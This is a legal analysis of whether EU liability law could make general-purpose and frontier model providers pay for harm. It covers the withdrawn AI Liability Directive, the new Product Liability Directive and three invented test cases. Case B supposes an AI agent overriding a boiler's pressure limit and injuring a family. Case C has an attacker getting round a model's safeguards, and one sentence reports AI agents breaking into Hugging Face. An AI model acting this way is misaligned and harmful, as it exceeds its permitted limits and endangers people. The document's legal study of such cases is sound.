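# Whether EU AI liability rules could reach general-purpose and frontier model providers

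## The companies, the laws and three test cases

AI liability law determines who must pay compensation when a product that uses artificial intelligence injures someone or causes them a loss. In the European Union, most of it is national law. Courts in the 27 member states apply their own countries' rules on carelessness, alongside common EU rules on defective products. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a directive to make compensation claims involving AI easier to win. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, before the European Parliament and the member states' governments had agreed on it.

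The Commission wrote that proposal largely around finished products in sensitive uses, such as software that sorts job applications. But much AI now reaches people through products that many companies build on a large model trained by another company. A person harmed by one of these products has usually had no dealings with the company that trained the model. Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether that company could be liable under the withdrawn proposal, the extensions suggested for it, or the law that remains.

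### From the model to the injured person

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The model provider is the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. It may run its own chatbot, but it also sells access to the model to other companies. An integrator is a company that builds the model into its own product. It typically adds instructions and data, perhaps connects the model to other software or to a machine, and offers the result under its own name. The user may be a consumer or a business. The injured person may be the user, the user's child or a bystander.

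Even without a separate model provider, there can be several people to sue. The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links between the proposal for AI Liability* (2024) gives the example of a street-cleaning robot that hits a baby's stroller. The parents could claim against the robot's manufacturer because the robot was defective, and against the cleaning company, the producer or anyone else whose carelessness contributed. If the robot runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company is also a possible defendant, though the one furthest removed from the accident.

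EU law distinguishes between AI systems and the models inside them. A system is a product people can use, such as a chatbot. This distinction follows from the EU's AI safety law, the AI Act, which regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). A system's risk depends on its use. The same text software is fairly harmless when it drafts advertisements but much less so when it ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it did not fit well into the risk levels the Commission proposed in 2021. Parliament and the Council (where national ministers sit) therefore added a separate chapter on models during negotiations. That chapter sets extra safety duties for the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. This is the nearest EU legal term to "frontier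 models".

The distinction creates a problem for liability because a rule about damage caused by an "AI system" does not explicitly mention the developer of the model inside it. Commission officials took the view in 2024 that claims could still reach that developer, but a claimant would have to persuade a court of this.

### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, the claimant must show that the defendant broke a duty, usually a duty to take reasonable care, that damage occurred, and that the breach caused it. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal since withdrawn, explains why this is hard with AI. The technology is complex, partly autonomous and opaque, so victims may find it "difficult or prohibitively expensive" to work out who is liable and to prove it, and some will not bring a claim at all.

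Strict liability does not depend on fault. Many European countries apply it to motor vehicles, on the reasoning that whoever operates something dangerous should pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. Product liability is also strict, in that the claimant need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A manufacturer can therefore lose a case despite having taken every sensible precaution, but can win if its product was dangerous without being defective.

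National courts apply both kinds of rules, and a victim can often plead them side by side, as the parents of the child in the stroller could. Each country has its own fault rules. The product rules come from an EU directive, which requires member states to pass national laws with a given effect, so a claimant in Graz relies on an Austrian statute and one in Lyon on French law. The two routes also protect different people against different losses. If the cleaning robot had hit a small company's van, the company would have had only the fault route, because EU product liability law compensates only natural persons. The same is true for a person whom an insurer overcharges because its AI discriminates, since financial loss alone is not enough for a product liability claim.

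### Three pieces of legislation

The AI Act is a safety regulation that applies directly in every member state. It bans certain practices and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that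 the Commission sent model providers requests for information about three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The Act does not compensate victims. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, argued for separate liability rules because a fine punishes the company but does not help the injured person.

The AI Liability Directive ("the proposed directive" from here on) was meant to help that person. It would have made existing fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, without creating a new right to compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that the defendant's fault had influenced what the AI did. This presumption was rebuttable, meaning that it would have held until the defendant disproved it. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault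 itself and show that the AI's output led to the damage. The Commission had also considered strict liability for especially risky uses, together with compulsory insurance, but deferred this stronger option to a later review. Most businesses that answered its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, while consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported it.

The third piece is the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* identifies two changes that matter for AI: the definition of a product now includes software and AI systems, and the possible defendants now include manufacturers of defective components. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* page records that the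 legislators signed the directive on 23 October 2024 and published it on 18 November. It came into force that December, and member states had two years to write it into national law.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The text as first published had "after 9 December 2026", which many law firm summaries still use, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the 9 to an 8. Whether the directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not when the injury occurred. Older products stay under the old rules unless, as Product Law Perspective (2026) notes, a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. That exception could matter more than the general rule for software that its developer revises every few weeks.

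*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog article for small Austrian businesses, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Austrian government had still not sent its implementing bill to parliament. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a member state turns it into national law. A claimant in a country that adopts its law late may have to rely on the old statute for a while, although national courts must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as they can.

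### How the proposed directive failed

The idea of EU liability rules for AI came from Parliament as much as from the Commission. In 2020 Parliament adopted a resolution, drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission answered on 28 September 2022 with the milder proposal described above. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the legislators then suspended work until they had adopted the AI Act, whose definitions the proposal borrowed. They resumed work in July 2024, when the Commission sent a version updated to match the Act's final wording. Parliament's legal affairs committee, with Voss in charge of the file, requested a further study, which Parliament's research service published on 19 September 2024. The committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025.

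Twelve days later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It said that it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to present a new proposal or try another approach. The US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but points out that the proposal's prospects had looked poor before the summit. This fits with what happened in May 2025, when Parliament's own internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection.

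The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) shows that the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice on 6 October. Several accounts date the withdrawal to February 2025, which is when the Commission announced it. The only remaining chance to reverse the decision was for Parliament to challenge it in court. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records that the committee voted against doing so on 3 December 2025.

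As of early December 2026, the EU has no liability law specific to AI. National law governs fault-based claims, and the new product liability rules take effect in a few days. Parliament is still divided over whether more is needed. In the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in October Parliament debated AI governance with that and similar incidents in mind. Socialist and Green members called for the AI Liability Directive to be revived. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. The centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments, telling members that there had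 been "a big reluctance by the Council" to take the directive forward. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he also said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. How much they cover depends a good deal on what has gone wrong.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases illustrate the differences. All of them involve the same general-purpose model, which a US company sells in the EU and which is capable enough to count as a systemic-risk model. In each case, the model and the products built on it reached the market after the new product rules began to apply.

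In case A, a home-improvement retailer uses the US company's model to run a repair assistant on its website. A customer changing a light fitting describes a wire and asks whether it is safe to touch. The assistant answers that it is, but the wire is live and the customer suffers a severe shock. The retailer is the integrator, and the user is also the injured person. A home-repair assistant does not obviously fall under any of the AI Act's high-risk uses.

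To win a fault-based claim against the model provider, the customer must show that the provider breached a duty of care, perhaps by releasing a model that it knew to be unreliable about electrical safety. The customer must also show that this breach led to the particular answer, which might instead have come from the retailer's instructions or product data errors, and that the answer led to the injury. The defence can contest the last step because a person chose to act on the answer. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but this customer asked because they could not tell what was right. Under product liability, the customer does not have to prove a breach of duty, but must show that the assistant, or the model inside it, was defective and that the defect caused the shock.

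In Case B, a heating company uses the same model to build an agent that controls boilers in its customers' homes, adjusting them through the night to save fuel. One night the agent overrides a pressure limit, and a boiler bursts and injures a family. Nobody had asked the agent a question, so there was no answer for a person to check. According to Syed and colleagues, the central difference between chatbots and agents is that with an agent, the same underlying error becomes an action that may be difficult to reverse.

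The family will have little trouble proving that the boiler hurt them, but it will be harder to establish why the agent overrode the limit. The model may have reasoned badly, the heating company may have instructed it to put savings first, or a sensor may have given it a false reading. Someone, probably not the model provider, also chose to connect the agent to the boiler in a way that let it exceed the limit. For a fault claim against the provider, the family would need to show that the provider itself committed a breach and that this breach contributed to the override. A product claim requires a defect, which could be in the boiler, the control system or the model. The agent may also count as a high-risk AI system, because the AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components of certain regulated products, including pressure equipment.

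In case C there may be no integrator. An outsider whose only connection to the model provider is access to the model gets round its safeguards and uses it in an attack that kills people in several countries. The attacker is plainly at fault, but may be dead, in hiding or unable to pay, so the victims' relatives turn to the provider. They would have to show that the provider owed them a duty to guard against deliberate misuse by a stranger, that its safeguards fell short of that duty, and that the attacker could not have done the same harm without the model. Under product liability law, they would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because a criminal could use it in this way.

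In a cross-border case, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim by default, and the meaning of fault varies considerably between member states. A widow in Spain and a widow in Poland could therefore have to prove different things against the same company, even with the same evidence.

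## The view that the 2022 proposal already covered model providers

The proposed directive predated the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. When negotiations resumed in July 2024, Commission officials nevertheless argued that the proposal already covered model providers, because it had never limited who could be a defendant.

### The officials' argument

In its analysis of the links between the three laws, dated 24 July 2024, the European Commission describes the proposed directive as covering fault-based claims against "any person", whether or not the AI Act regulates that person. It mentions providers, hackers and deployers (the AI Act's word for professional users of an AI system). The Commission reasons that the directive applied wherever an AI system caused damage, and that a system built on a general-purpose model is still an AI system. The defendant could be anybody whose fault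 influenced that system. A company that trains a model carelessly may influence every product built on it, so an injured person could have used the directive to sue that company.

The articles of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) support this view fairly well. They define the defendant as "the person against whom a claim for damages is brought". The claim must concern damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce an output when it should have. One of the recitals, which are numbered explanations placed before the articles, mentions the provider and the user of a system, but only as examples of people who might be at fault.

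The officials give two examples of harm that starts with a badly trained model. In one, universities use a detector that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's text. The detector is a high-risk system because the AI Act's high-risk list includes software for catching cheating in tests. If the model inside it is poorly trained or fine-tuned, the detector may flag an honest student's text as AI-written, and the student could lose access to education. In the other, a bank uses a tool that combines many general-purpose models to spot suspicious activity. The AI Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category, but a wrong result could still cost a customer money.

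The student and the bank customer could not normally use product liability law, which requires an injury or damage to property or data, so they would have to show that somebody was at fault. The officials contrast them with the owner of a smartphone whose battery explodes because of an AI system inside it. The owner could claim against the manufacturer of the phone, the AI system or the model, without having to find out why the system produced its output.

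The examples offer little support on that point. They describe a poor model without identifying the duty that its developer broke, and the company that fine-tuned the cheating detector could just as easily be the integrator. A better example in the same analysis involves a provider that fails to train its car insurance pricing tool on relevant data, which national law treats as negligent. A claimant could try the same argument against a model provider. But a pricing tool has a single purpose, so a court can judge which data were relevant to it. A court would have more trouble deciding what data a model needs when its developer does not know whether customers will use it to mark essays or control boilers.

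Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2025), a Madrid law professor who has served on the Commission's expert group on liability, reads the draft directive more narrowly in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*. The draft borrowed the term "AI system" from the AI Act, which treats models separately. Read literally, the draft therefore does not seem meant for general-purpose models, although an update could have changed this.

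The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), a companion paper of the same date, also separates models from AI systems. But on the officials' reading, a model provider is liable for a fault that affected the product, even if the product rather than the model caused the damage. This seems the better interpretation of rules that apply to any defendant's fault, but it does not resolve the problem for rules the draft tied to high-risk systems. As Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell notes, a model without a fixed use cannot belong to that category, so on a strict reading such rules would not apply to it.

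Coverage would have helped claimants with evidence (Article 3) and causation (Article 4), but their claims would still have rested on national law.

### What Articles 3 and 4 offered

Article 3 would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a specific high-risk AI system that the claimant suspected of causing damage. An injured person could have asked for this before suing if the company had refused a direct request and the facts made a claim plausible. During a lawsuit, the court could also have ordered disclosure from a company that was not a defendant, once the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty in question, unless it could prove otherwise.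 This presumption was the only part of the directive that would have relieved a claimant of proving fault.

The European Commission limited disclosure under Article 3 to high-risk systems because the AI Act makes companies document those systems in detail, and it did not want to expect similar records from companies with lower-risk systems. By 2024 this reason largely no longer applied to model providers, because the final AI Act requires them to document how they trained and tested a model and how it performed in evaluations. Yet the Commission's *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024), which officials sent to governments on the same day as the two papers, still limited disclosure to high-risk systems.

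The update changed the definition of "provider", which might have mattered. The 2022 draft used the definition in the Commission's original AI Act proposal, which dealt only with AI systems. The update used the one in the final Act, which includes companies that develop general-purpose models. If the model was inside a high-risk product, a court could perhaps have ordered the model provider to disclose what it knew. The provider would have argued that Article 3 concerned a specific high-risk system, whereas its training records concern a model that it sells to many customers. A court could also have sought information indirectly, by ordering the maker of the high-risk system to hand over the model documentation that the AI Act entitles the maker to receive.

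Article 4 dealt with one link in the chain of proof, the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Under Article 4(1), the court would have presumed this link if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved that the defendant broke a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, or the court had presumed this under Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
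- The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The recitals give two examples of how the influence condition applies. If a company fails to keep an AI system within its proper area of operation and damage occurs outside that area, the failure probably influenced what the system did. Failing to file a document with an authority probably did not, even if the law required the filing.

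Only breaches of certain AI Act duties counted against the provider of a high-risk system. Article 4(2) listed five: using training data of adequate quality, designing the system to be transparent, designing it for effective human oversight, making it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and immediately correcting or withdrawing a system that did not comply. The list included none of the AI Act's duties for model providers, and the July 2024 update did not add any. Officials left open whether Article 4 should name those duties, a question that depended partly on whether the duties protect individuals.

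Being off the list would also have had a disadvantage for a model provider, because the general rule in Article 4(1) would have applied. Under that rule, a breach of any suitable duty in EU or national law counted, including the ordinary duty to act as a reasonable developer would. In the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024), Belgium asks whether a claimant who proves a fault outside the list loses the presumption. Czechia doubts that the restriction to listed faults is appropriate, since lower-risk systems have no equivalent. More kinds of carelessness could have counted against a model provider than against the maker of a high-risk system such as a hiring tool, though the claimant would have had to prove them without a statutory list and often without disclosure.

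For high-risk systems, the presumption applied by default, unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, Article 4(5) allowed it only where the court considered proof excessively difficult. A person suing a model provider would have had a good argument that it was, because the recitals give opacity and autonomy as reasons for finding excessive difficulty, and it is hard to think of a better example than having to show how a developer's training choices led to one particular answer. But Poland complained that the test was vague and expected courts to apply it inconsistently, since it did not settle whether they should judge the difficulty objectively or by the particular claimant's situation. The Netherlands thought the conditions in Articles 4(4) and 4(5) would almost completely undermine the presumption's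 value, because the parties would spend so long arguing about whether it applied.

A model provider's position would therefore have depended on the product its customer built. The table compares the possibilities, based on a literal reading of the text as updated in July 2024.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Model provider, model in a high-risk system | Model provider, model in another system |
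|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure (Article 3) | Yes, if the claim is plausible and the order proportionate | Uncertain | No |
| Presumed breach if the defendant ignores the order (Article 3(5)) | Yes | Only if the court could make the order | No |
| Breaches that count towards the presumption of causation (Articles 4(1) and 4(2)) | Only the five listed AI Act duties | Any duty directly intended to prevent the damage | Any duty directly intended to prevent the damage |
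| Presumption that the breach influenced the output (Articles 4(4) and 4(5)) | Yes, unless the claimant has reasonable access to proof | Yes, unless the claimant has reasonable access to proof | Only if proof is excessively difficult |
| Proof that the output caused the damage | Claimant's task | Claimant's task | Claimant's task |

In case B, the heating company's agent probably counts as high-risk, so the family could have used all the directive's aids against the heating company. The family could also have used the presumption of causation against the US model provider, but it would first have had to prove that the provider was at fault, perhaps with only the documentation that the heating company held. In case A, the customer could not have used Article 3, because the repair assistant is not high-risk. The directive might not have applied to case A at all, because a recital excluded damage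 caused by a person who acts on an AI system's advice.

The model's systemic-risk status would not have helped the relatives in case C. The European Commission's companion paper confirms that a system built on such a model is high-risk only if it meets the ordinary tests, which depend on its use. A general chatbot would normally fall outside Article 3. Its developer must still test the model for systemic risks, try to reduce them and keep records of serious incidents, and the relatives would want to see those records.

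These gaps would have mattered more in some countries than in others. According to the governments' comments to the Council of the European Union, French courts can already order a company to produce evidence before a trial and can presume a causal link. Belgium has no procedure for preliminary evidence, and Austria generally does not permit it. A student wrongly flagged by a cheating detector might have managed without Article 3 in Lyon, but would have found it harder in Graz.

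### France and Belgium on scope

France wanted to stop the negotiations, and one of its arguments concerned model providers. In its comments of October 2024, it argued that French liability law had adapted to new technologies before and could do so again, and that the draft was too complex to help victims. It also said that the AI Act had gained "substantial new obligations" for providers of systemic-risk models since 2022, and questioned the relevance of a directive that did not cover them. It suggested considering when the presumption of causation should apply if such a provider breached Article 55 of the AI Act, which includes duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the model against cyberattacks.

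France made its remark about coverage while discussing Article 3, on disclosure, where the officials' "any person" argument does not help much. The remark may therefore not contradict what the officials had written three months earlier, that claims could reach model providers, though it seems to. On Article 4, France took a view close to theirs. It observed that the presumption covered damage from any type of AI system, even where the claim involved neither a provider nor a deployer, and asked why disclosure was so much narrower. A model provider could therefore be a defendant under the directive, as the officials claimed, but claimants could not get the evidence they needed to win, which was closer to France's complaint.

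Belgium objected to using the AI Act's categories at all. It accepted that they might suit a safety law but doubted that they were relevant to procedural rules for victims. It saw no reason for the draft's assumption that causation was easier to prove when a system was not high-risk, and asked why victims of low-risk systems should have less protection. It would have preferred to put special rules for AI into the Product Liability Directive.

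Belgium's argument fits general-purpose models well, though it did not mention them. The AI Act sorts products by their use, but much of the difficulty of explaining an output comes from the model. The model is the same in cases A and B, and equally opaque. Yet the family with the boiler would have had the presumption by default, while the customer with the light fitting would have had to argue for it.

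Denmark, by contrast, wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems. It feared that a presumption for all AI would push suppliers of lower-risk products to pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones, which would undermine the AI Act's graduated approach. This concern is reasonable for a small software company but weaker for the provider of a systemic-risk model, which already has to evaluate its model and reduce risks.

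Hacker (2022), a German law professor's critique of the proposal, also ties liability to use, arguing that high-risk rules, including those on liability, should apply to general-purpose models only in the high-risk uses for which they are deployed. The US company could then be subject to those rules for the boiler agent but not for the repair assistant. Developers would not have to treat every possible use as high-risk. But this approach would do little for the victims in case C, because no business chose the harmful use and no list of products would include it.

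### The Presidency's redraft

Hungary chaired the talks in the second half of 2024, when it held the Council's rotating presidency. Many governments had complained that Article 4 was too complicated, and on 25 October Hungary circulated a much shorter version for a meeting on 11 November. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024) lists the deletions. The Presidency removed Articles 4(2) and 4(3), including the references to AI Act duties and the distinction between high-risk and other systems. It also removed Articles 4(4) and 4(5), so the presumption no longer depended on how hard the link was to prove. From Article 4(1), it removed the reference to a duty of care, the words "reasonably likely" and the separate condition that the output gave rise to the damage. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output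 caused the damage, and the defendant could still have rebutted the presumption.

The redraft did not mention general-purpose models, so a claimant would still have had to rely on the officials' view that anyone at fault could be a defendant. But once a claimant had established fault, the presumption would no longer have depended on whether the defendant had made the model or the product, or on whether the product was high-risk. If the directive applied at all, the customer in case A would not have had to persuade the court that proof was excessively difficult. In case B, the model provider would have lost the defence that the family had reasonable access to evidence.

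Removing the duty of care could have helped claimants in another way. The original text required the duty to be directly intended to protect against the damage, and the Presidency removed this requirement along with the duty. National law would then presumably have decided which faults counted. Belgium had explained that under its law, breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault even if the rule does not protect the victim's interests. A Belgian court might therefore have applied the presumption to a model provider that broke the AI Act, even if the Act did not protect the claimant's interests.

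The effect of deleting "reasonably likely" is less clear. The presumption still required the fault to have influenced the output, but with no indication of how probable that influence had to be. A strict judge could have asked the claimant to prove the same link that the presumption was meant to supply.

The Netherlands had wanted the presumption to go further and cover the whole link from the fault to the damage. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering was defective, and the claimant will struggle to find out which. The family in case B has the same problem if the heating company blames a faulty valve. The redraft would not have solved this problem, because the family would still have had to show that the agent's output caused the explosion.

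The Presidency also did not offer a new text for Article 3. It asked governments whether they agreed with disclosure before a lawsuit, and whether the directive should use the Product Liability Directive's wording on disclosure, which is not limited to high-risk systems. Finland had already told the Council of the European Union that it strongly opposed pre-trial disclosure, and Sweden was not convinced it was needed. Unless Article 3 changed as well, a person suing a model provider over an ordinary chatbot would have had an easier presumption of causation, but no right under the directive to see records that might prove the provider's fault.

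## The European Parliament study that proposed extending the directive

The officials' argument depended on judges accepting that "any person" at fault included a company that had made only the model. A study requested by Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed the simpler solution of naming general-purpose AI in the directive. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* appeared in September 2024, about five weeks before Hungary circulated its shorter text. It was written by Philipp Hacker, the German law professor who had criticised the proposed directive two years earlier. Hacker also recommended turning the directive into a law on all software, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability. The headline of Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* attributes these ideas to Parliament itself,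 but a study by an outside author does not commit Parliament's members.

Parliament and the governments were still free to adopt any of these proposals, because they had not yet agreed on the AI Liability Directive's text. Noerr's *AI Liability Directive: Study of the European Parliament on AI liability* (2024) describes the directive as still at the beginning of the formal procedure. In May 2024, most governments had expressed major reservations about continuing the talks, as France recalled in its comments to the Council of the European Union. Covington & Burling's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* (2024) wrongly states that Parliament and the governments informally agreed on the text in December 2023. The law firm probably confused the proposal with the Product Liability Directive, for which the European Parliament lists a Council letter of 24 January 2024 confirming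 a compromise text.

### What the Commission had not examined

Before proposing a law, the Commission compares the options and their likely costs in an impact assessment. The committee asked Hacker for a "complementary" one that would answer specific questions. He found that the Commission had explored too few options and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially for strict liability. This mattered to Parliament, which had wanted strict liability since 2020.

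Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists the options that Hacker thought the Commission had neglected. The Commission could have combined strict liability with a cap on compensation. It could have presumed negligence in more situations, or made every defendant prove that it had not been careless. It could also have proposed a directly applicable regulation instead of a directive.

Hacker also addressed doubts, shared by several governments, about whether the directive was still needed now that the Product Liability Directive covered software. He concluded that it was, because product liability law leaves out much of the harm that AI can do. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, he listed discrimination, violations of personality and other fundamental rights, damage to property used for work, purely financial loss, and harm to the climate and environment.

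Some of these losses could easily start with a general-purpose model. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on the US company's model, and the tool marks down women because of a bias in the model. The rejected applicants could not use the Product Liability Directive, even if the model was defective, but a fault-based claim might succeed. Czechia, however, read the study as suggesting that liability for discrimination is strict, in which case a directive about fault would not apply to discrimination claims. EU law already eases the burden of proof in some discrimination cases, and Czechia also wanted to know how the new presumption would fit with those rules.

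### General-purpose AI as "high-impact" AI

The proposed directive limited court-ordered disclosure to high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. Hacker wanted to replace these with a wider category of "high-impact" AI systems. According to LexBlog, this category would have included the existing high-risk systems, general-purpose AI, AI in vehicles and other transport, and software for insurance other than life and health.

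His reason was that the AI Act grades systems by their danger to society, whereas a claim for damages concerns harm to one person. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, had illustrated this with a society of a million people in which an AI application could significantly harm only five. Lawmakers may reasonably decide that five victims are too few to justify strict safety rules for the application, but those five still need compensation, however low the average risk was. The paper also pointed out that self-driving cars counted as high-risk under the draft AI Act but were exempt from its core duties, so a liability rule that referred to those duties would not have helped a pedestrian injured by one.

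This argument works well for cars and insurance, but it explains less about why a general-purpose model belongs in the category, since the danger of such a model still depends on how people use it. The better reason to include these models is that a developer that sells one model for thousands of uses holds evidence relevant to all of them, and a person harmed should not lose access to that evidence because the product involved is missing from the AI Act's list.

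It is also uncertain what "general-purpose AI" would have covered. Linklaters refers to systems such as ChatGPT, while Noerr refers to models such as GPT-4. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose system must itself be able to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT can, but the retailer's assistant in case A, which answers questions about home repairs, may not be able to. If the category covered only systems, the customer with the light fitting would still have had to argue that the assistant fell within it. Hacker probably meant to cover models too, because he tied one of his main proposals to duties that the AI Act imposes on model providers.

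### Evidence and causation

Under that proposal, if a claimant proved that a provider had breached one of its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, the court would have presumed that the breach led to the harmful output. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* lists the duties that counted: evaluating the model, mitigating systemic risks and keeping documentation. France made almost the same suggestion about Article 55 a month after the Parliament study appeared.

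Because Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models, the developer of a smaller general-purpose model would not have faced this presumption. A claimant could probably still have obtained the developer's records and relied on the directive's general rule on causation.

The provider could have rebutted the presumption. Linklaters gives the example of a company that broke the AI Act at first but later corrected the breach. Pointing out that all machine-learning models make mistakes would not have been enough. As Hacker explained in 2022, even an almost perfect system could in theory have made the exact error that caused the damage. If courts accepted this defence, every developer could use it in every case, including those whose carelessness had made the error much more likely.

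Hacker also proposed a second presumption, for failures that come after the AI has produced its output. The most important is a failure of human oversight, which this presumption would have linked to the damage. Under the original text, the court would have presumed only that a fault had influenced the output, but a supervisor who ignores an alarm does not influence what the system has already done. Belgium made the same criticism in its comments to the Council, saying a company could easily show that the output would have occurred even if someone had been watching. Belgium thought a presumption linking the output to the damage would have been more useful.

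He wanted a lower threshold for disclosure than a plausible claim. Claimants who did not compete with the defendant would have had to show only that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. The defendant would then have had to present its evidence in a form that a consumer or their lawyer could understand.

Italy had concerns about even the original threshold. It told the Council that its law rarely lets a person demand evidence before there is any sign of fault, and that the rule could encourage unfounded claims. MediaLaws focuses more on trade secrets. A claimant that is not a competitor today may become one, so the law would need to define competitors strictly and ban using the information for other purposes. This concern is reasonable when the claimant is a software company that has lost money, but hardly when it is a family whose boiler has exploded. The requirement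 of clarity may be the more serious difficulty. A model provider can rewrite its test reports in plain language, but it may not know why the model produced a particular answer. MediaLaws therefore suggests that developers would first need duties to make their systems explainable.

### The boiler case under the study's scheme

In case B, the family could have asked a court for evidence from both the heating company and the US company. They would have had to show only that the boiler had injured them and that an AI agent controlled it. Under the original directive, their right to the US company's records was uncertain.

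Next, the family would have had to prove a breach. The records might have shown that the US company had skipped an evaluation, or had failed to document serious incidents in which agents ignored safety limits. Proving a breach would still have been hard, because Article 55 is about systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm, and a court could well decide that a company can comply with it fully without ever considering domestic boilers. The family would have had a stronger case if the same weakness had appeared in agents across many industries.

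If the family had proved a breach, the court would have presumed that the breach led the agent to override the limit. The US company could have answered that a broken sensor had reported a safe pressure, or that the heating company's instructions would have led any model to do the same. Under the study's proposal, as under the Commission's text, the family would still have had to show that the override, rather than a faulty valve, burst the boiler.

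They could also have used the presumption about oversight against the heating company. If an alarm sounded after the override and nobody responded, the court would have presumed that this failure contributed to the explosion. That claim would have been easier than the one against the US company, and many lawyers would probably have started with it.

Hacker therefore also considered how the companies should divide the compensation. LexBlog describes two options, which lawmakers could have combined. The first was to presume that all the companies liable for the damage bear equal shares. If the heating company, the US company and the sensor's manufacturer were all liable for damage of €300,000, each would owe €100,000 unless it could justify a different division. The second was to ban contract terms that remove or greatly reduce a downstream company's right of recourse, meaning its right to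 recover money from a company further up the chain. The heating company could then have claimed the US company's share from it even if the terms of service ruled that out. Linklaters reports that Hacker also wanted the Commission to draft model contract terms for dividing liability.

These rules would have affected the family only indirectly, but they could have affected the model provider greatly. Equal shares are also a rather crude starting point, because a company that supplies a model for a few cents per request would bear the same presumed share as the company that decided to connect it to a boiler.

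### Whether a provider can foresee the harm

MediaLaws objects that the presumption would have applied to harm that a provider could not have foreseen, because nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model. It adds that the duty to mitigate "possible systemic risks" was vague. A provider could not know whether it had done enough until the AI Office published a code of practice setting out which risks to assess and what to do about them.

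Hacker had used the first argument himself. In 2023, Parliament wanted the AI Act to require all developers of such models to assess risks. Hacker revised his 2022 paper to object that developers would have to consider "almost every imaginable high-risk scenario on the planet". He thought most of that work would be wasted, since only a fraction of the imagined uses would ever exist. But he thought it sensible to reserve the heaviest duties for the most important models. The final AI Act largely did this, which may explain why he was willing to attach liability to Article 55 in 2024.

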